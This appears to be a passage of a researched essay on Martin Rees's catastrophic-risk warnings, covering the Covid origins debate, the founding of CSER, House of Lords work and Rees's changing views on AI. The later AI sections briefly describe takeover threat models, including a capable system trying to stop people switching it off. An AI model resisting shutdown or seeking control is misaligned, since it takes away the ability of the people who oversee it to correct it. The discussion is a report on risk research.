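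Scholars still disagree about whether Covid began at the Huanan market in Wuhan. In 2022 the biologist Michael Worobey and his colleagues argued in Science that early cases clustered around the market and swabs containing the virus clustered near its wildlife stalls. The physicist Weissman (2026) disputes their argument in *An Article in Science on Wet-Market Covid Origins is Unreliable*, pointing out that only 35 of the 155 cases in the Science paper had a known link to the market. Investigators found no virus in 457 samples from 188 animals there. The 11 market patients whose virus could be classified all had the same version of it. Another version, found in people with no link to the market, looks more like the virus's relatives in wild animals, which suggests that the virus was already circulating elsewhere.

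Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds, as Weissman partly acknowledges. Doctors missed many early cases, and the infected animals could have been sold before anyone took samples. He also notes that his paper bears directly only on the market theory, not on other ways an animal might have infected people. He thinks a laboratory origin is much more likely, but for reasons he gives elsewhere. Experts on the other side complain, in the University of Sydney's *COVID conspiracies are threatening efforts to prepare for the next pandemic* (2025), that journalists have encouraged conspiracy theories by giving the two explanations equal weight.

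*This is Going to Surprise Some People* (Turley, 2026) reports that Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden White House's response to Covid-19, is among those who have changed their minds and now thinks a leak is the most likely explanation. But in August Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* reported that superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, still favoured a natural origin by about the same margin as two years earlier. The blog's author had won $250,000 by betting that they would. He admitted that he was relying on the science and, at least as much, on a general rule that decisive evidence about a controversial event rarely turns up between four and six years afterwards. Rees and Pinker's deadline fell within that period, about five years after the outbreak began.

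More documents on the origin of COVID may yet appear. In *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*, Kamb (2026) reports that a retired CIA officer is disputing the American government's claim that it cannot release more of its intelligence on the subject. Kamb wrote the article for a campaign group that wants the files opened.

### Rare disasters and reassuring trends

Pinker's argument against Rees, which never depended on Covid-19, began with psychology. He argued on Long Bets that people judge a disaster more probable when they can easily imagine it, and that an engineered plague is very easy to imagine. He added that gloom brings social approval, because "pessimists are seen as serious and responsible, optimists as complacent and naive". This would explain why so many predictions of doom have been wrong, such as the prediction that the "Y2K" computer bug would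 end civilisation.

He then argued from the record that an extreme and very specific kind of event that has never happened is unlikely to happen in any given short period. The successful bioterror attacks he could find were far below Rees's threshold. A religious cult made 751 people ill without killing anyone, and the American anthrax letters killed five. Few people want senseless destruction, and only a small fraction of those have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a disease. Even then, mishaps, incompetence, informers and surveillance tend to wreck complicated plots. A successful plot must meet all of these conditions, and each one reduces the number of dangerous people.

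Pinker's last point is his best, because it gives a reason why attacks are rare and not just why people fear them. His psychological points are weaker. They show how someone might overestimate a danger, but Rees points to an opposite bias, the habit of ignoring whatever hasn't happened yet, and nobody can tell from psychology alone which bias is stronger. Pinker's reasoning about plots also does little to rule out accidents, which laboratory workers could cause without malice. They already have the skill and have no reason to hide from the police. The skill required may also fall. In 2018 a Canadian team reported making the extinct horsepox virus from scratch, which implied that smallpox could be made too, although the team were professionals and not loners.

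Rees accepted that the improvements Pinker describes are real but replied that they can create undue confidence. In finance, he argued, many years of gradual gains can disappear in one sudden loss. He thinks pandemics and cyber attacks work the same way, with rare but extreme events making up most of the total risk.

A hypothetical example shows how this could be true. Suppose small biological incidents kill ten people every year, and a catastrophe that kills 100 million happens once in a thousand years on average. The catastrophe then causes an average of 100,000 deaths a year, ten thousand times as many as the small incidents. Yet a given century has a 90% chance of passing without one, and anyone who studied the records of such a century would conclude that the danger was trivial.

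Pinker agrees that wars and pandemics have what statisticians call a thick tail, meaning that extreme events are unlikely but not astronomically so. He and Rees disagree about how often the man-made extremes occur. Rees's reply has a weakness on this question, because it would apply equally well to any imaginable disaster that was large enough. It gives a good reason to take precautions against an engineered pandemic but no reason to think one is likely.

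Four years could not have settled this question. Suppose someone thinks two estimates of the chance of a disaster are equally likely to be right: the 14% calculated above and a much more optimistic 1%. If nothing happened, they should become about 54% confident in the 1% estimate. If there was a disaster and it was proven to be man-made, they should become about 93% confident in the 14% estimate. Because the origin of Covid-19 is unknown, nobody can say which adjustment to make.

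Proof of a lab leak in Wuhan would vindicate Rees on bioerror and be strong evidence that research can accidentally kill millions of people. It would be much weaker evidence for his warning about a loner with the mindset of an arsonist, because the Wuhan Institute of Virology is a large, well-equipped state laboratory.

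## From the lectures to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at the University of Cambridge, began with a taxi ride in Copenhagen in 2011, about a year after the Reith Lectures. Huw Price, a philosopher, was going to a conference dinner and shared the taxi with Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who had helped to found Skype. Price asked him what he did these days. Hebden (2015) reports in *Playing with Technological Dominoes* that Tallinn was spending much of his time trying to persuade people to pay more attention to the danger of AI. Price told the University of Cambridge that Tallinn, when he was feeling gloomy, thought cancer and heart disease were each less likely to kill him than an accident involving AI.

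Price became Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge that October. He talked to Rees, and they arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture at the university. When the three met there, they agreed to set up a centre.

CSER had a name long before it had a research team. Its website opened in June 2012, and the University of Cambridge announced the project that November, when it had neither premises nor long-term funding. By the following summer, a humanities research centre at the university had agreed to host it, Tallinn had given start-up money, and the founders had joined Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in applying for a large European grant. But in May 2014 Rees still wrote in *Existential Risks*, a paper for a Vatican conference, that he and his colleagues "plan to inaugurate a research programme". In April 2015 Hebden found that CSER was a network of people and not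 yet a physical place, with three researchers due to start by the summer. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had joined in late 2012 to build it up, told her it was a misconception that a university simply gives money to a centre with famous founders.

### What each founder brought

In CSER's (2021) account of its tenth anniversary, Tallinn recalled that the study of existential risk in 2011 needed money, talented researchers and academic credibility. He supplied some of the money himself, while Price and Rees could do more about credibility. Price told Hebden that they had chosen very well-respected advisers "to counter any perception of flakiness". Whitehead, in *Cambridge University study centre focuses on risks that could annihilate mankind*, counts 26 scientists who had signed up by the first public lecture, including Stephen Hawking and the geneticist George Church.

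Price and Tallinn also argued that computers may one day exceed human intelligence, because evolution has already fitted that intelligence into a skull, which puts an upper limit on the complexity it requires. The resulting machines could harm us without hating us. Gorillas are going extinct, Price pointed out, because people control the gorillas' habitat and arrange it to suit human needs. The argument from evolution shows that a thinking machine is possible but not when one might be built, and raw computing power may not be enough if nobody knows how to organise it. The comparison with gorillas holds only if the machines would be in control, which sceptics doubt.

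Hebden writes that under Rees's influence, CSER soon broadened its agenda to include synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering. Rees had also pressed Cambridge for years to use its experts on large questions of policy. Tallinn remembered that the founders had three visions: strong links with the British government, more influence for the subject in the wider world, and deep academic research. In CSER's summary, he does not say who held which, but Rees's later work in Parliament makes him the obvious candidate for the first.

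### The evidence for a link with the lectures

CSER's anniversary account traces the centre's origins to the taxi ride and *Our Final Century*, Rees's 2003 book. It also describes his path from student membership of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, through Pugwash in the 1980s, to the presidency of the Royal Society, when he moved from full-time research towards science policy. Whitehead also credits the 2003 book with getting people talking about existential risk. No founder mentions the Reith Lectures in any of these accounts, although the timing suggests a possible link, since Rees warned of "bio-error or bio-terror" on the radio in June 2010 and was announcing a centre to study such dangers less than two and a half years later.

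One sentence in the university's 2012 announcement comes closest to linking the lectures to the Centre. It cites *From Here to Infinity*, the book version of the lectures, and *Our Final Century* as examples of Rees's work on catastrophic risk. But the sentence lists his credentials and doesn't explain why the three men began working together.

CSER could easily have come about without the lectures. Rees had published his main ideas about catastrophe seven years before the lectures. Price took up his Cambridge chair sixteen months after the last broadcast, and he approached Rees after a conversation about AI. The notices and audience reports of the lectures do not list AI among the dangers. The lectures and CSER have Rees and several ideas in common, but there is no documented evidence that the lectures led to CSER.

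### What CSER kept and what it added

Of the risks in Rees's lectures, biotechnology carried over most directly to CSER's work. In March 2015 CSER opened a series of monthly seminars with a debate about experiments on H5N1 bird flu, in which researchers had added mutations until the virus could spread through the air between ferrets. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, used the method Rees recommends and multiplied the probability of an accident by the harm it would do. An escape was unlikely, but the resulting pandemic could kill more than a billion people. He calculated that each year of this work in one laboratory carried an expected toll of at least 2,000 deaths. He thought the research too dangerous even if the true figure was a thousand times lower, at two deaths.

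Derek Smith, a Cambridge biologist and co-author of one of the original studies, replied that the research was essential because it could reveal which mutations matter and whether governments should spend millions preparing for a pandemic that might arise naturally. Lipsitch's calculation leaves out these possible benefits. But to justify the experiments on Lipsitch's figures, Smith would need to show that they save, on average, over 2,000 more lives per laboratory each year than safer research could. That is difficult to show when nobody has yet used the knowledge they produced.

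Rees's concern with networks survived in a different form. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* lists CSER's research areas as biological risks, the global environment, AI, and the management of extreme technological risks in general. Networks have no heading of their own, but they affect all four. At the anniversary panel, Ó hÉigeartaigh said the right question about climate change was how it would interact with other hazards and make the world less safe, not how it could kill everyone. Rees wanted more attention to climate scenarios that are perhaps less than 5% likely but could be twenty times worse. At exactly 5%, such a scenario adds as much to the expected damage as a disaster one-twentieth as bad that is certain to happen (0.05 × 20 = 1), so planning only for the most likely outcome would be a serious mistake.

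Extinction became a much larger subject for Rees after the lectures. He explained why in *The world in 2050 and beyond* (Rees, 2014), the Harvard lecture, with a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit. If one disaster killed 90% of humanity and another killed everyone, the second death toll would be only about a tenth higher. But the second disaster would also prevent the existence of everyone who might have lived afterwards, perhaps trillions of people, and anyone who counts those lives will think it incomparably worse. Rees did not insist on counting them, but said people who do should give extinction more attention than its probability alone would suggest.

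He added that the research would be worthwhile if it reduced the probability of a catastrophe "by one in the sixth decimal place". If the catastrophe would have killed all seven billion people then alive, a reduction of one in a million would save 7,000 lives on average, not counting future generations. But nobody can measure so small a change, so the same argument could be used to justify a research centre that achieved nothing.

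Rees knew of one case in which scientists had assessed a risk to the whole planet. Some people feared that particle accelerators might convert the Earth into hypothetical particles called strangelets, or tear space apart. Rees was among those who pointed out that cosmic rays collide with much greater energy throughout the Galaxy and have done neither. Even so, he would have felt uncomfortable promising a congressional committee that the chance he was wrong was less than one in a billion, because physicists' understanding at such energies is shaky. Researchers on engineered diseases and AI are in a worse position because they have no comparable natural events to observe.

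Some of CSER's researchers came to worry less than Rees about bioterror. The 2021 panel thought there had perhaps been too much focus on it over the previous twenty years, because the largest biological weapons programmes had belonged to states. Lalitha Sundaram, a synthetic biologist who had joined CSER, thought it very unlikely at the time that a single bioterrorist, Rees's greatest fear, could kill large numbers of people, though this might change within ten or twenty years. *The Era of Global Risk* (2023), a collection that Rees co-edited with Beard and colleagues, even includes a chapter by Natalie Jones called "Beyond 'Error and Terror'".

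In 2010 Rees asked scientists to care what becomes of their ideas. That responsibility later became a matter for institutions as well as individual conscience. CSER brings biologists and AI researchers together with people who study risk, and Sundaram described its approach as collaboration instead of telling other scientists "you're a risk". This probably makes it easier for researchers to raise doubts early, before doing so means accusing a colleague. It also gives CSER a reason to stay on good terms with the people whose work it assesses.

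### Results, and CSER in 2026

The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a case study for the 2021 national assessment of university research, describes two results in enough detail to judge them. The first is the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, an informal group of MPs and peers. A 2018 paper, which Jones co-authored as a doctoral student, recommended creating it. CSER's researchers then helped to set it up and ran its secretariat for the first year. The group's coordinator testified that it would not exist without the centre's research.

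The second result concerns *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report CSER wrote with the Future of Humanity Institute. It urged AI researchers to take more care over what they publish and suggested sometimes assessing the risks before publishing. In early 2019 the AI company OpenAI delayed publishing some of its results, which started a wide debate among AI researchers.

Universities write these case studies to show their influence, and the testimonials come from people who worked with them. The parliamentary group is still strong evidence of influence, because the steps from the paper to the group are easy to follow. But such a group cannot make law, and the Future Generations Bill promoted by its co-chair, Lord Bird, was only a draft. The evidence on OpenAI is weaker because, although the company did what the report recommended, it might have done so anyway.

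CSER has had trouble keeping a director. Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, took over in July 2023 (CSER, 2023). The Future of Life Institute's support had allowed CSER to fund the post for five years, according to the institute's grant notice, *University of Cambridge*. Connelly returned to Columbia much sooner, for a senior post in AI. CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024) offered his successor an initial one-year term while CSER made the case for a permanent post.

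S. M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki, became CSER's director in March 2025, according to *Sonja Amadae* by the Institute for Technology and Humanity, the part of Cambridge to which CSER now belongs. Amadae was still director in May 2026, when CSER launched a free course and textbook on nuclear weapons, the danger that first made Rees a campaigner. In the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*, Amadae warns of a possible new arms race and says that the biggest challenge is "overcoming cynicism".

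### Extreme risks in the House of Lords

Rees took the same concerns into Parliament. The House of Lords' *Lords Committee to consider hazardous risks to the United Kingdom* (2020) lists him as one of the twelve members of a special inquiry into how the government assesses and plans for disasters. He declared his research at CSER as a relevant interest. The House of Lords' *Risk Assessment and Risk Planning* (2021) records that he sat on the committee in January 2021 when it took evidence from Simon Beard, a CSER researcher. The committee's conclusions are therefore not independent support for CSER's views, although its other members included two former defence secretaries who knew about emergencies independently of Rees.

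Its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, found the British system deficient and too inflexible, according to the House of Lords' *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*. When peers debated it in January 2023, Rees criticised the government's published register of risks. Influenza was the only pandemic the register had rated as a major threat, and the government had taken little advice from outside experts in compiling it. The register also gave the likelihood of each disaster over only the next two years, whereas Rees (2023), in *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, wanted the government to plan perhaps twenty years ahead.

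The period a risk register covers matters a great deal if a danger is growing, as Rees thinks the dangers of engineered pandemics and cyber attacks are. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a disaster is 0.5% this year. Over two years it is about 1%, which a minister might reasonably put aside. Over twenty years it is about 10% if the annual risk stays the same, and about 25% if the annual risk rises by a tenth each year. A two-year register would show about 1% in both cases, though they call for very different amounts of preparation.

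The government had already accepted part of the committee's advice. Its new resilience framework proposed a head of resilience, an annual statement to Parliament, an academy to train specialists, and regular exercises. Rees welcomed these but also asked for a cabinet minister with full-time responsibility, and for an independent institute that could tell Parliament whether ministers' claims about resilience were true. The institute responds to his political pessimism, because an outside body could embarrass ministers who neglect distant disasters.

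### How Rees's view of AI changed

In 2014 Rees took the idea of a machine takeover seriously but cautiously. In the Vatican paper he said people might have to confront the possibility of a computer network that could "develop a mind of its own and threaten us all". He told his Harvard audience that such a machine might have goals unrelated to human wishes or treat people as an encumbrance. He also repeated the mathematician I. J. Good's argument that a superintelligent machine could be the last invention humans need to make, since it could design its own successors. But he discussed all this as something that might happen after 2050, and noted that experts disagreed about whether it was worth worrying about.

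The introduction to *How soon will robots take over the world?* (Rees, 2015) described AI as "hurtling" us towards a post-human future. In the article itself, Rees was less sure and wrote that nobody can predict technology decades ahead.

By 2019 he was giving more attention to the present. In *On the Future* (Rees, 2019), an address in the House of Lords based on his 2018 book of the same name, he said that people who receive a prison sentence or a poor credit rating should be able to learn the reasons and contest them. An algorithm that nobody can explain would deny them this, even if it made better decisions than humans on average. He was also concerned that personal data was moving power from governments to global companies. He said "the jury's out" on whether machines would ever have general superhuman abilities.

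He has since become more sceptical of a takeover. Kundu reports in *Professor Lord Martin Rees on artificial intelligence* that in November 2024 he thought the hype about AI was exaggerated and worried more about malfunctions than superintelligence. He expected progress to level off, as it had in spaceflight. The first Moon landing came twelve years after the first satellite, and much less happened afterwards. The comparison shows that a technology can slow down, but it doesn't show when AI will. Spaceflight slowed partly because governments stopped spending as much on it. AI had not levelled off by 2026, when Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the existing trend on tests of hacking.

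Rees later said on the podcast Keen On America that he was "very skeptical" about an AI takeover. He worried more about engineered diseases and dependence on networks, whose failure, he said, could cause society to collapse within "two or three days". The programme contrasted him with Geoffrey Hinton, its guest the day before, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI. Fortune reported that Hinton put the chance of a takeover at 10% to 20%, though he called this a "wild guess".

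This was partly a disagreement within CSER from the beginning. Ó hÉigeartaigh told the interviewer Richard Sergay that Rees was particularly worried about biological weapons, while Price and Tallinn feared AI systems that people could not effectively control. The two concerns about AI overlap, since a system that runs an electricity grid could cause a blackout whether it had a fault or a goal of its own. They need different precautions, because spare capacity and manual controls would help against a fault but might not stop a capable system that was trying to keep people from switching it off.

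Rees's scepticism applies only to the coming decades. In August 2025, Faggella's *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside* summarised Rees's belief that humanity is a stepping stone to artificial minds that will build their own successors. According to Faggella, Rees thinks the real tragedy would be wasting the chance of a more diverse future, not losing our species. Most people who fear a takeover, by contrast, think losing humanity would be the catastrophe. Rees's position is consistent with the astronomical view in his third Reith lecture, but it depends heavily on whether the machines would be conscious, because otherwise nobody would be there to enjoy the future they built.

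Other peers want to stop superintelligence altogether. In a debate on 29 January 2026 (Hansard, 2026), Lord Hunt asked the government to seek an international moratorium on developing it. Lord Strasburger called a moratorium and binding international rules "our only hope", but Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. Rees had long said that rules on biotechnology would be unenforceable too. By his reasoning, though, the most powerful AI should be easier to control than biotechnology, because companies currently train it in large data centres that inspectors could find, as they can find the facilities for making nuclear weapons.

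In *AI Regulation Bill*, Rees (2026) told a Lords committee in June 2026 that the use of machines for legal work, accountancy and surgery "clearly needs regulation at a national level". He also repeated the advice from his 2014 lecture that people should keep their minds "open, or at least ajar" to transformative advances.
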